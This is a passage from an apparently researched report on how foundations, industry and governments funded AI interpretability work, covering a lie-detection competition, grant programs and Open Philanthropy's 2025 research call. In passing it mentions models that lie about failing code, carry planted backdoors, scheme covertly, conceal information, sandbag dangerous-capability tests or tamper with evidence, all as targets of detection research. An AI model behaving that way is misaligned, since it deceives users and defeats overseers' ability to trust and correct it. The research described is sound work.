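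The early-career fellows are harder to classify because Schmidt Sciences' announcements list their names and posts but not their projects. Judging by their wider research, two of the 2024 fellows belong on the list. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Macquarie University, has worked on mechanistic interpretability, and Eric Wong of the University of Pennsylvania develops ways to explain models' predictions. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR AI, is a possible addition from 2025. According to *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow*, his project addresses backdoors (hidden behaviors that an attacker plants in a model) and accidental misalignment. Researchers can look for both with or without white-box methods. That makes three fairly clear cases among 53 fellows.

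Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley was an early-career fellow in one of the first two cohorts, in 2022 or 2023, and went on to co-found Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for understanding AI systems. Fellowships like his may matter more to new organizations than the list of recipients suggests, because a researcher with two or three years of personal funding can develop an idea before raising money for an office and staff. However, the timing alone doesn't show that Steinhardt's fellowship helped to create Transluce.

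### The lie-detection competition

Schmidt Sciences took a more direct interest in interpretability in 2026, when it opened a pilot program for the field and organized a competition with Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). Cadenza Labs is a research group that studies lie detection, and NDIF is a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers inspect and alter large models running on remote computers. *Red Team*, by the three organizations, describes the central question as how best to detect lies and how much white-box access adds to black-box tools.

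The organizers count a statement as a lie if the model believes it to be false. They infer the belief from what the model says consistently when it isn't under pressure to lie. For example, a model is lying if it sees its code fail a test and then tells the user that the code works. The organizers started from Liars' Bench, a collection of 72,863 labeled lies and honest answers from four models with published weights. Open Philanthropy had funded the postdoctoral position of Sam Marks, one of the benchmark's four authors.

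Red teams create new datasets of lies that should be hard for current detectors to catch. An accepted team receives $10,000 and up to $2,000 in computing, then another $15,000 if its dataset meets an agreed specification. Blue teams build detectors without seeing the final test data. Their detectors might use follow-up questions to the model (black-box) or a probe on its activations (white-box). *Aletheia's Quest*, by Cadenza Labs, NDIF and Schmidt Sciences, describes the blue-team stage, with nine dataset teams and $50,000 in prizes. If every red team earned the maximum, the payments, computing and prizes would total $293,000, less than the average AI Safety Science project receives.

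A detector gives each statement $x$ a score $s(x)$, with higher scores for likelier lies. The organizers rank detectors by a measure called AUROC, which, ignoring ties, is

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(s(x_{\text{lie}}) > s(x_{\text{honest}})\big)$$

for a randomly chosen lie and a randomly chosen honest statement. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. The final ranking uses the average over all the test datasets. With nine datasets, a detector that was perfect on one and guessed on the other eight would average only about 0.56, so a team can't win by recognizing one kind of lie.

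Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* argues that hiding the test data forces blue teams to show that their tools reveal deception nobody told the teams about. This improves on asking researchers whether a feature looks meaningful, and it offers funders of interpretability the kind of common score they have lacked. But the labels depend on what the model says in other contexts, so a white-box detector gets credit only for agreeing with behavioral evidence. A team could also win with a probe that detects lies reliably without anyone understanding how the model produces them.

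The submission deadline was July 26, 2026, and the organizers planned an awards event in Boston for August 25, followed by a report on the competition. This was too late to influence anyone's agenda between 2023 and 2025. The competition may be better evidence of changes within Schmidt Sciences, since a funder's priorities can change when it hires someone who knows the field. Peter Hase, who represents Schmidt Sciences among the organizers, has a research background in interpretability.

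### The AI Safety Fund

AI companies also paid for outside research. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million. Meridian Institute's *Meridian Partner, Frontier Model Forum, Launches New AI Safety Fund* (2023) lists the four companies as donors, along with Eric Schmidt, Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and Patrick J. McGovern foundations. The announcements give only a single total, so the companies' share is unclear.

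The Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, an association of AI companies, took over. The Forum has a conflict of interest because the grants often support research that tests AI companies' products, and an outside manager gave applicants some protection from this. The change does not appear to have affected the subjects of the latest awards, because the fund issued the calls for them in late 2024, while Meridian was still in charge.

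For its first round in 2024, the AI Safety Fund approached researchers instead of holding an open competition. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, the money was for evaluations, red-teaming and benchmarking, and only for work on deployed models. Outsiders normally lack access to the weights of deployed proprietary models, so these terms left little room for interpretability, though they did not forbid it.

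The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* (December 2025) lists the second round's 11 grants, which were chosen from over 100 proposals and total more than $5 million. None of the project titles concerns interpretability. One grant went to Apollo Research for "black box" monitors that watch AI agents for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of their own aims. Open Philanthropy's 2023 startup grant to Apollo had been partly for interpretability. The new grant required Apollo to do black-box work, but Apollo had proposed the project, so the grant doesn't show that the fund changed Apollo's direction.

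The AI Safety Fund and the first round of AI Safety Science together had more than $20 million to spend. Their only award clearly for interpretability was Jin and Sachan's, worth perhaps $370,000. Open Philanthropy's awards wholly for interpretability came to $8.1 million over a slightly longer period. So both programs, one of them partly financed by AI companies, also preferred evaluations. This makes it less likely that Open Philanthropy's turn toward evaluations in 2024 was specific to its own staff.

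### What lists of awards leave out

A list of awards can reveal errors in a funder's description of itself, as the three excluded subjects in the AI Safety Science program show. But it is a poor guide to how the money was divided, because neither Schmidt Sciences nor the Forum gives an amount for each project. If Jin and Sachan's award was twice the average, interpretability's share of the $10 million was about 7 percent rather than 4. The dollar totals may also omit support in kind, such as free computing, which could help a white-box project that needs many chips more than a larger grant would.

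A bigger problem is that probably few interpretability researchers applied to the AI Safety Fund, since its calls were for work on biosecurity, cybersecurity, agent evaluation and synthetic content. The fund's choice of those subjects probably mattered more than the reviewers' preferences. The absence of interpretability grants would be strong evidence of those preferences only if many interpretability researchers had applied. If five of 100 proposals had been about interpretability and the fund had picked 11 winners at random, it would have chosen none of the five about 55 percent of the time. With 20 such proposals, it would have chosen none of them only about 7 percent of the time.

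## Government science funding

In 2024 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly funds university research, announced a $9 million award to Northeastern University for a shared research service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). The award is larger than the combined total of Open Philanthropy's listed awards wholly for interpretability. David Bau, whose lab Open Philanthropy was already funding, leads the project with four other Northeastern professors. According to NSF, the service is meant to let US researchers study the internal computations of very large language models, which universities could not do at the time.

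### Why universities needed a shared service

White-box research on a large model requires machines with enough memory to hold it. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) notes that running a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of memory. A high-end AI chip has 80 gigabytes, so a lab would need at least 13 of them just to load the model. At $2.50 an hour per chip, running them for a year would cost about $285,000, roughly half of what Bau's lab received each year from its 2024 Open Philanthropy grant. The lab would also need people who could split the model across several machines and make experiments work on the split model.

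Paying to query a commercial model allows only black-box work. In Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence*, Arjun Guha, a leader of the project, explains that experiments on a model's internals require running it very differently from standard commercial use, and that the infrastructure for this did not exist.

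Most researchers therefore worked on weaker models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues looked at 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 percent studied no model that scored above 40 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gets 25 percent. Much better open models came out during that time, so the team suspects that cost and engineering were part of the reason. Some researchers also choose small models because they are easier to understand, and a shared service would not change that.

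### How a remote experiment works

Suppose a researcher wants to know what a Llama model does when three particular neurons are highly active. On her laptop, she writes a few lines of Python using NNsight, the project's free software. She names the model, gives it the prompt "The truth is the", sets the three neurons to 10 and marks the model's output to be saved. NNsight records these instructions as a graph before running anything. The graph lists each operation, the values it takes from the model and the values it puts back.

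NNsight then sends the graph as a text file to NDIF, which passes it to machines that already have the model loaded. If the model is too large for one machine, each machine holds a slice of the weights and receives a full copy of the graph. The model processes the prompt normally until it reaches the chosen layer, where the server replaces the three neurons' values with 10. The model then continues from the altered activations. NDIF collects the values that the researcher marked, and her program downloads them. In this example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the model produces a word with the opposite meaning, such as "lie" instead of "truth". If the researcher had also marked a layer's activations, she could have downloaded them and trained a probe on them.

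Many researchers can share one loaded copy of a model on NDIF because each experiment changes only the activations in its own run. Garçon, Anthropic's internal system for the same purpose, needs a separate copy for each user, which is much more expensive. Sharing also means that researchers don't have to wait for the model to load. In tests by NDIF's researchers, sending an experiment to NDIF was faster than running it on a dedicated machine for models with about three billion weights or more.

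NDIF's main limitation is that it can host only models whose weights it can get. Companies could install the same software on their own servers and let outsiders run approved experiments on proprietary models without handing over the weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues encourage this, but NSF cannot require it through its award.

### What NSF has paid, and who uses the service

NSF commits the money in installments. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a copy of the federal award record, lists an initial commitment of $1,609,400. The award runs from May 2024 to the end of April 2028. By August 2025, less than a third of the way through, NSF had committed $6,191,643, more than two-thirds of the announced $9 million. The award is a cooperative agreement, so NSF staff stay more involved than they would with an ordinary grant.

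NDIF's service is running and free to use. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, it uses chips in Delta, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and is open to researchers and teachers with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. Others can run NNsight on their own hardware. A web app also lets users run experiments without writing code. NDIF's notice that the service is open is probably more current than NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* (2026), which still describes what NDIF "will" provide.

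It is unclear how many people use NDIF's service, because NDIF's descriptions of it give no number. Ecosyste.ms' *National Deep Inference Fabric* records 37 stars (bookmarks by developers) and 13 forks (copies made by developers) for the server's code in January 2026. Those numbers are small, but someone who only sends experiments to NDIF has no reason to bookmark or copy the code. NDIF also helped organize the lie-detection competition, which gave outside teams a reason to try the service. This evidence doesn't show whether the service has changed what other labs study.

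The same code record dates the project to July 2023, more than nine months before the award began. NSF therefore paid to expand something that Bau's group had already started. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues credit NSF with supporting NNsight and NDIF, a facility that other researchers can also use. Seven of the authors also had private support. Six, including Bau, were funded by Open Philanthropy, and the seventh had a regrant through Manifund, a website that hosts regranting programs.

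### Safe Learning-Enabled Systems

NSF also ran a safety program partly funded by Open Philanthropy, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023). It offered $20 million over two rounds, with grants of up to $800,000 for three years or up to $1.5 million for four. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to NSF for the program, a quarter of the planned total. A forum post from the time, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, reports that the call followed a year of negotiation.

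NSF made the award decisions, though Open Philanthropy staff could observe the review and read the comments with the reviewers' names removed. Nobody employed by Open Philanthropy or Good Ventures could take part in a proposal, even unpaid. Open Philanthropy could still influence the program through the subject of the call, which the partners had agreed on before anyone applied.

That subject included interpretability, as the call stated that safety might sometimes require new methods for "reverse-engineering, inspecting, and interpreting the internal logic of learned models". But every proposal also had to define precisely what it would mean for a whole system to be safe, state the conditions under which this would hold, and explain how to check it. An engineer who wants to prove that a drone will never hit the ceiling can meet those requirements, but they are much harder for a researcher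 studying how a language model represents facts, because the result would be an explanation rather than a guarantee.

In the first round, NSF announced $10.9 million for 11 projects, an average of about $990,000. According to the project summaries, eight concern robots, vehicles, power systems or similar systems that act and learn, two concern generative AI, and one concerns detecting inputs unlike a model's training data. None aims to explain a model by examining its internal computations, so none counts as an interpretability award. The detection project is perhaps the closest, because such detectors often use a network's activations, but its purpose is to recognize unfamiliar data.

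Awards in the second round are harder to count because the evidence comes from individual grantees. Adams (2024), in *Improving the safety of LLM foundation models*, reports an $800,000 award to Han Zhao and Tong Zhang at the University of Illinois for monitoring and certifying language models. *Safe Learning-enable System for Autonomous Vehicle* describes a project led by Xi Peng, which was not on the first list and so presumably belongs to the second round. The project's publications include methods for explaining an image model's predictions through concepts that people recognize, such as the visible signs of a tumor. This is the closest the program comes to an interpretability award, though the project is about vehicles.

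*Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025), from a February 2025 meeting of the grantees, notes that most of them had backgrounds in control theory, cyber-physical systems (machines run by software) or formal methods, so the organizers also invited researchers in machine learning theory and language processing. Interpretability has a small place in the resulting agenda, as a possible way to help defend language models against attacks.

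Open Philanthropy's own 2022 call also included interpretability, and six of its 24 original recipients worked on it. In the NSF-managed program that the foundation put money into, none of the first 11 awards were for interpretability. The calls differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that a funder's interest in a subject has little effect on what gets funded if the subject is one option among many and the applicants and reviewers come from other fields.

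Interpretability researchers did better in programs where applicants propose their own subject. UC San Diego's *Making Everyday AI Safe and Trustworthy* describes an NSF award to Lily Weng, who is designing networks that explain their decisions in terms of familiar concepts. George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI’s hood* (2026) reports $674,100 over five years for Ziyu Yao to work on mechanistic interpretability. That is about $135,000 a year, enough for one or two doctoral students. Europe has funded a similar project, listed in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, that studies the internal mechanisms of language models and aims to establish a standard benchmark for mechanistic interpretability.

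### The US science budget in 2025

In the spring of 2025, NSF terminated more than a thousand grants, and the White House asked Congress to cut the agency's budget by more than half. Congress approved a much smaller cut in early 2026. There is no sign that the terminations or the budget cut ended the interpretability work described above. In August 2025, after most of the terminations, HigherGov still listed the NDIF award as ongoing, with its 2028 end date unchanged. In 2026, NSF featured NDIF among its achievements, and Yao's award was new that year.

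The cuts may still have affected the field. The record gives no date for the increase to $6.2 million, so NSF may have committed all of it before the cuts began, and the last $2.8 million could still arrive late or not at all. Some Safe Learning-Enabled Systems grants were also due to run into 2026 or later, and the status of each is unclear. The program had planned awards only for 2023 and 2024, so the cuts did not end it, but they may have made a successor less likely when workshop participants had just argued for one. The cuts may also have affected new applicants, but award records would not show whether NSF turned down an interpretability project in 2025 that it would have funded a year earlier.

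### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a research body in the British government's science and technology department, opened a broader fund, the Alignment Project, on July 30, 2025, with just over £15 million. It offered up to £1 million per project for research on keeping AI systems from doing harmful things their developers did not intend. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that the fund would cover interpretability as well as alignment and control (keeping AI systems from causing harm even if they try to).

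By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million (about $36 million) and had made 60 grants. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* lists the fund's partners, including Canadian and Australian government bodies, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI, and several foundations and investors. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, so the money was only partly public. However, the government ran the competition, and applicants dealt with its rules.

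More than 800 applicants from 42 countries sought funding from UK AISI's Alignment Project. UK AISI invited 101 of them to submit full proposals and funded 60, or about 7 percent of all applicants. *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* set a timetable that was quick for a government fund. First applications were due on September 10, 2025, and staff planned to finish the shortlist a week later, which would have meant sorting more than 100 applications a day. Shortlisted applicants then had four weeks to improve their proposals with help from a staff member, and UK AISI planned to give its decisions between November 5 and 19.

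The announcement does not say how many of the 60 grants concern interpretability, and none of the three projects it describes is clearly about it. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system whose two components communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow its reasoning. This would make the system easier to inspect, though through its messages rather than its activations. A group of economists is studying how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on a training method whose results are easier to predict.

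Three examples are too few to estimate the share of grants that went to interpretability. Even if 12 of the 60 grants were for interpretability, a random sample of three would include none of those 12 about half the time. UK AISI also chose its three examples to show the program's range. The safer conclusion is that interpretability was eligible but was not the fund's main theme. UK AISI describes the portfolio as spanning mathematics, learning theory, economics and cognitive science.

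These grants came too late to influence what groups studied before the end of 2025, except by encouraging some to write proposals. They also may not lead to steady funding. UK AISI at first planned another round for the summer of 2026, but by August its web page *The Alignment Project* described a similar program as unlikely that year. The institute still expected to run other academic grant programs.

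### Why public money rarely started new organizations

Government funders mostly paid for work at existing institutions. All 11 projects in the first round of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems were at universities or a university's research institute, as was NDIF.

| | NDIF | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Alignment Project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | $9 million announced, $6.2 million committed by August 2025 | $20 million planned | £27 million |
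| Awards | 1 | 11 in the first round | 60 |
| Largest possible award | — | $1.5 million | £1 million |
| Who could apply | — | US universities and research nonprofits | Universities, nonprofits and companies |
| Planned time from deadline to decision | — | 6 months | 8 to 10 weeks |
| Interpretability awards | 1 | 0 in the first round | Not stated |

Eligibility rules explain part of the pattern. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems excluded companies, such as Leap Labs and Guide Labs, and organizations outside the United States, such as Apollo Research in London. FAR AI and EleutherAI were probably eligible, because the program accepted applications from independent research nonprofits in the US. Either they did not apply or NSF turned them down, but NSF does not publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, so its public records do not show which.

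Review time was a bigger obstacle for a group that was just starting. The first deadline was May 26, 2023, and NSF aimed to decide within six months. Open Philanthropy made its startup grant to Apollo that June. A professor with a university salary can wait until November, but the founders of a new nonprofit may have no income until a grant arrives. NSF also warned that anyone who hired staff before it had signed the award did so at their own risk, which a university can take more easily than a group with no savings. The British timetable shows that a government can decide much faster if it chooses a different procedure.

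The terms of a grant mattered even when the amount was large enough. Apollo's startup grant was about the size of the largest award in the NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, but Apollo could spend it on getting established. An NSF grantee might have to make a similar sum last four years and spend it only on the proposed project. Those terms suit a professor who wants to add two students to a lab, but they don't cover an office, an operations manager or a change of plan in a new organization's first year.

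Payment rules caused a similar problem in Britain. UK AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and pays in advance only in exceptional cases. A nonprofit with a monthly payroll of £60,000 would need at least that much in the bank before it started, and more if a report was late. LawZero, a new nonprofit, still won a grant, but it is an unusual case. Its founder is one of the best-known researchers in AI, and Schmidt Sciences, which had already supported his safety research, named him as a member of the Alignment Project's advisory board. The board's role was to guide strategy, while expert reviewers and a separate moderation board assessed the proposals.

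Overhead is a weaker explanation for why grants favor universities. The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program set no special limit on overhead, so a university that charged 55 percent on top of research costs would keep about $284,000 of an $800,000 grant for overhead. A new nonprofit that had never negotiated a rate with the government could usually claim only 10 percent, which left it less for rent and accounting but more for research. The lower rate makes public grants less attractive to a new group, but it gives an agency no reason to prefer universities. Schmidt Sciences also limits overhead to 10 percent, and its grants still go mainly to universities.

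The US government can fund new companies through an NSF program that helps small businesses turn research into products. HigherGov's *RELAI* records a one-year, $275,000 award from this program in September 2024 to Relai, a small firm working on the reliability of language models. The program suits a company with something to sell better than a nonprofit that publishes its findings. The Alignment Project also sought startups, including interpretability companies. A forum post, *Call for alignment, control, & interp startup proposals*, advertised amounts from $100,000 up to $1 million or $2 million.

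An independent group can still benefit from public money without receiving a grant. If its researchers have a US affiliation or collaborator, they can use NDIF to run experiments on models they could not afford to host. NDIF is most useful for short experiments, such as altering a few activations or collecting data for a probe. Training a large SAE requires activations from a huge amount of text, so a group that wanted to train one would probably still have to raise money for its own chips.

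## What the requests for proposals asked for

A request for proposals is better evidence of what a funder wanted than a list of awards, because the funder writes it before anyone applies. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy opened a call for technical AI safety research in which a third of the topics concerned model transparency. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences opened a call for interpretability research alone.

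### The terms of the 2025 call

Open Philanthropy expected to spend roughly $40 million in five months, and more if it received enough good applications. Its technical safety team had granted the same amount in all of 2024, according to a job advertisement (Open Philanthropy, 2025). Grants would typically range from $50,000 to $5 million.

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) describes several kinds of grant. The simplest covered only expenses such as computing and queries to commercial models. A project grant also covered salaries, usually for six months to two years. New professors could ask for money to start a lab, and existing research nonprofits could ask for general support. Applicants could also seek money for a new organization or a new team inside an existing one, but Open Philanthropy warned that these grants needed more checks and had to meet a higher standard. Someone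 with an untested idea therefore probably had a better chance with a one-year project than with a plan for a new organization.

Applicants began with a 300-word expression of interest, and Open Philanthropy aimed to reply within two weeks. In the first version of its call, *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy hoped to decide within about two months of an application. In a later version, the two months began with the full proposal. Applications closed on April 15, though the form stayed open until July 15, mainly for people whom Open Philanthropy had asked to revise their ideas. It warned late applicants to expect slow replies because most of its staff had moved to other stages of the project. Even so, a founder could expect an answer sooner than from the NSF safety program, which planned six months for review.

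### Favorites and topics with a high bar

Open Philanthropy divided the call into 21 research areas. It starred eight favorites and marked three others with daggers to show that it would have a high bar for them, advising applicants to avoid those three if they had a choice. Seven areas were under the heading "model transparency", and only one of them had a star, compared with the two or three that an even spread would have given them. Four of the eight starred areas were in adversarial machine learning, in which one team tries to make a model misbehave and another tries to stop it.

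The count of stars slightly understates the interest in white-box methods, because some favorites elsewhere in the call also depended on these methods. One was the search for alternatives to adversarial training. In adversarial training, developers find prompts that make a model misbehave and train it to respond differently. Latent adversarial training, the subject of Stephen Casper's earlier grant, does not require developers to find those prompts.

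Open Philanthropy also favored research on estimating the probability of rare misbehavior. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100 million uses. A developer who runs a million tests has about a 99 percent chance of never seeing it, but if customers use the model a billion times, it will happen about ten times. With a white-box approach, researchers can try to calculate the probability from how the model's activations are distributed, without waiting for an example. In the study that Open Philanthropy cited, this approach did worse than a black-box method that sampled more of the inputs likely to cause the behavior and then corrected for the oversampling. Open Philanthropy still preferred the white-box approach because it might work for behaviors too rare or complicated for any search to find.

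### The seven model-transparency topics

Open Philanthropy's guide to the research areas (2025) set out conditions that proposals had to meet and qualities that would help them. The table gives the conditions for model transparency. A baseline is an existing method that researchers compare a new one against.

| Topic | Mark | What a proposal needed |
|---|---|---|
| Applications of white-box techniques | Star | A comparison with the strongest white-box and black-box baselines |
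| Activation monitoring | None | Strong baselines, and probes that detect bad actions as the model runs |
| Finding feature representations | None | A stated limitation of SAEs and related methods to address |
| Toy models for interpretability | None | An important unexplained phenomenon, or a small network likely to teach something new |
| Externalizing reasoning | None | A model much stronger when it reasons at length in plain language, beyond what companies already do, and a clear budget |
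| Interpretability benchmarks | None | No fixed condition |
| More transparent architectures | Dagger | A working language model, evidence that it is easier to interpret, and a clear budget |

The topic of externalizing reasoning fits the usual definition of interpretability least well. The aim was to train a small model that could do little in a single pass through its network but much more when it wrote out its reasoning. People would then read the text instead of the activations. Excluding this topic leaves six on interpretability in the stricter sense.

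For activation monitoring, Open Philanthropy's choice of baseline depended on the data available. If a researcher had thousands of labeled examples of a model writing insecure code, they had to compare the probe with a model fine-tuned on the same labels. With few labels, the right baseline might be a model prompted to spot insecure code. A probe that performed worse than the baseline could still be worth having if the two together caught more insecure code than the baseline alone. Open Philanthropy also preferred probes that detect when a model is about to make a false statement over probes that recognize a false statement in the prompt. It knew of no case in which such methods had yet proved useful for realistic oversight.

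One condition in this section contradicts itself, because Open Philanthropy wrote that it wanted probes and not steering, then that steering was "within scope for this section". It probably meant to refer readers to the topic on applications, where steering is the first suggested task.

Toy models are small networks that researchers build to isolate something they don't understand in large ones. For instance, a researcher might train a tiny network to update probability estimates as it processes a sequence, then work out exactly how it does so. Open Philanthropy wanted more toy models that had been fully reverse-engineered, partly because researchers had relied on a few well-known examples, and a technique that works on those may not work elsewhere. It preferred projects that would eventually apply their findings to language models.

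The topic on benchmarks addressed the lack of an agreed way to measure progress. Researchers can train a network to carry out an algorithm they already know, then check whether an interpretability method recovers it. Open Philanthropy worried that these networks can be unrealistically tidy, for example with each step of the algorithm in its own component. A method could score well on them but fail on a real model, where one component may do several jobs.

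### Why applications were a favorite

Open Philanthropy starred applications because interpretability had produced so few of them. It wrote that people had found few cases in which interpretability methods beat black-box ones. Among other examples, it cited an attempt to reduce a model's bias by steering it with SAE features, which worked no better than careful prompting.

Open Philanthropy argued that interpretability was still worth funding because a partial understanding of a network could already reduce risk, and because trying to use the methods was a good way to improve them. It suggested looking for situations where prompting fails, such as when a model keeps concealing something after a user asks about it directly. It also suggested using white-box methods to find out whether a model was deliberately underperforming on a test of dangerous abilities.

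Open Philanthropy required a fair comparison, but the white-box method did not have to perform better. It expected current techniques to fail at many of the suggested tasks and offered to fund research into why. Researchers who doubted interpretability could therefore apply as easily as enthusiasts, which matters for the call's influence. However, researchers who wanted to understand a network without any immediate use in mind had to apply under a topic without a star.

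### Why it asked for work beyond sparse autoencoders

Open Philanthropy called SAEs and the methods derived from them a significant breakthrough in finding what a model represents, but it also listed several problems. An SAE never reconstructs the activations perfectly, and the part it misses seemed important and persistent. It was often unclear whether a feature stood for one concept or several. SAEs also tended to find very specific features when a more general one might describe the computation better.

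Other doubts concerned the assumptions behind the method. An SAE represents each feature as a direction, but Open Philanthropy cited weak evidence that language models represent some things in more complicated ways. Training also rewards an SAE for using few features at a time. This suits a concept such as the Golden Gate Bridge, which most texts never mention, but is a poor fit for a word's position in the text, because every word has a position and the model may always represent it.

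Open Philanthropy also preferred techniques that differed substantially from existing ones, because it wanted to avoid concentrating on a small part of the possible research. SAEs were already the most widely studied approach, and many people were working on modifications to them. One suggestion was to break down a model's weights, which stay the same for every input, instead of its activations. Thoughtful changes to SAEs were still eligible.

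Published research had already raised these problems with relying on SAEs. In February 2025, Open Philanthropy included them in a $40 million call for proposals, which gave researchers a financial reason to take them seriously. It said in the call that more unusual projects had a better chance of funding than another variation on the SAE.

### Why transparent architectures faced a high bar

Researchers can try to design new models that are easier to understand instead of interpreting existing ones. Open Philanthropy discouraged such proposals, saying that the idea had "historically exerted an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability" and that the foundation's staff might lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. Open Philanthropy had funded one such project, at FAR AI, around 2023.

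A project had to lead eventually to a language model at least as capable as Pythia-70m, which has about 70 million weights, roughly a thousandth as many as a large Llama model. This was easier than showing that the new model was more interpretable. To show that, applicants might run the same interpretability technique on the new model and a conventional one and compare the results. Open Philanthropy also warned that describing a component in words isn't progress in itself, since anyone can describe matrix multiplication in words.

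The evaluators' admittedly limited expertise is a different kind of reason from their doubt about tractability. If they cannot recognize a good proposal, a high bar keeps them from funding bad ones but also turns away good ones. This mark was probably the least welcome part of the call for companies such as Guide Labs, which were building interpretable models.

### What the evaluators knew

Open Philanthropy described the whole list as "biased toward areas that our grant evaluators have familiarity with". It did not claim these were the most important directions in AI safety, and it expected its priorities to change. Open Philanthropy also shared the guide on a forum for alignment researchers, where it called the guide "opinionated" and asked for comments on the ranking.

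Jake Mendel, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, was a research scientist at Apollo Research before he became a grantmaker, according to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. Open Philanthropy's guide cites Mendel's research on how features are arranged in a network, and work by his former Apollo colleagues on alternatives to the standard SAE. His experience may explain why the section on features is so detailed. It also means Open Philanthropy learned of some of the doubts about SAEs from someone who had worked on the problem, not only from published papers.

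The bias toward familiar subjects may come from staffing rather than one person's preferences. MATS says its trainees at the foundation may now draft a section of a future call under a mentor's guidance, which usually takes a long literature review and many conversations with outside experts. Somebody must have time for this work, and if nobody on the staff knows a field well enough to supervise it, the call may cover that field briefly or not at all.

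The headings also reflected the staff's view of the field. Open Philanthropy put singular learning theory, the approach of the nonprofit Timaeus, under the theoretical study of how networks generalize, so an applicant who searched only the model-transparency topics could have missed it.

### Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot

Schmidt Sciences' 2024 agenda for AI safety did not mention interpretability, but in January 2025 Apollo Research published a review of open problems in mechanistic interpretability on the foundation's behalf. The foundation's pilot program came more than a year later, with applications due on May 26, 2026.

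Schmidt Sciences offered between $300,000 and $1 million for projects lasting one to three years. The budget did not depend on the project's length, so applicants could request the full $1 million for a one-year project. They could also request money for computing or use the foundation's machines. The foundation limited overhead to its usual 10 percent.

The program's only subject was deceptive behavior in language models. Schmidt Sciences wanted tools that could detect this behavior or steer a model away from it, and applications that would make models more useful to people. It defined deception as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or best. Researchers can apply this definition only if they can already read what the model represents, which was part of the program's goal. In practice, many researchers would have to infer a model's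 beliefs from its behavior in other contexts, as the organizers of the lie-detection competition did.

Schmidt Sciences counted more than lying as deception. It included misleading omissions, misplaced confidence, flattery at the expense of truth, and tampering with evidence. For example, a model might recommend an investment and describe its past returns accurately, but leave out a fee that it knows would change the customer's mind. A probe for false statements would miss this because every sentence is true.

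Schmidt Sciences also wanted interpretability tools to outperform methods that do not use a model's weights. For steering, it hoped to see improvements on prompting and ordinary fine-tuning. It would still consider negative results, such as a demonstration that a widely usable fine-tuning method consistently beats steering based on interpretability. The foundation said it might invest much more if the pilot showed meaningful progress, which gave grantees a reason to look for early practical successes.

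Schmidt Sciences excluded research on interpretability methods with no clear application to deception, such as work on SAE training objectives, unless the researchers tested the effect on monitoring or steering. It also excluded general-purpose auditing tools, adversarial robustness and methods for eliciting a model's full capabilities unless the researchers assessed the effect on deception. Open Philanthropy had encouraged capability elicitation as an application of white-box techniques.

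Some of the excluded work could fit a companion program. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI* (2026) asks for research on how training shapes a model's internal representations, and on when changing those representations works better than training the model on its behavior. An interpretability researcher could pursue these questions without studying deception, but would still need to connect them to the reliability or safety of AI systems.

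### The two calls compared

| | Open Philanthropy, 2025 | Schmidt Sciences, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing date | April 15 | May 26 |
| Planned total | About $40 million for all topics | No figure in the call |
| Size of grant | $50,000 to $5 million | $300,000 to $1 million |
| Length of a project | Usually 6 months to 2 years | 1 to 3 years |
| Subject | 21 areas of AI safety, 7 of them on model transparency | Deceptive behavior in language models |
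| Black-box methods | Comparison required for applications of white-box techniques | Tools expected to outperform them |
| Changes to SAEs | Eligible if they address a stated limitation | Eligible if tested on monitoring or steering deception |
| General support | Available to existing research nonprofits | None, only projects |
| New organizations | Eligible, with a higher bar | No special provision |

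Open Philanthropy and Schmidt Sciences both wanted researchers to show that studying a model's internals was worth the effort. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected funders would be, because an Open Philanthropy program officer advised Schmidt Sciences' safety program and both funders were responding to much the same research. Open Philanthropy left more room for studying networks without a particular use in mind, because it had separate topics for features, toy models and benchmarks.

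### One project under both calls

Suppose a university lab wants to improve the formula for training an SAE. The usual formula charges for the total strength of the active features, which makes the SAE underestimate them. Take activations that consist of a single feature with true strength $a$. If the SAE already has the right direction, it chooses its estimate $f$ to minimize

$$(a - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

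The best choice is $f = a - \lambda/2$, provided this is positive. With $a = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the SAE gives a strength of 0.9 instead of 1, because the small error adds less to the loss than the lower penalty removes.

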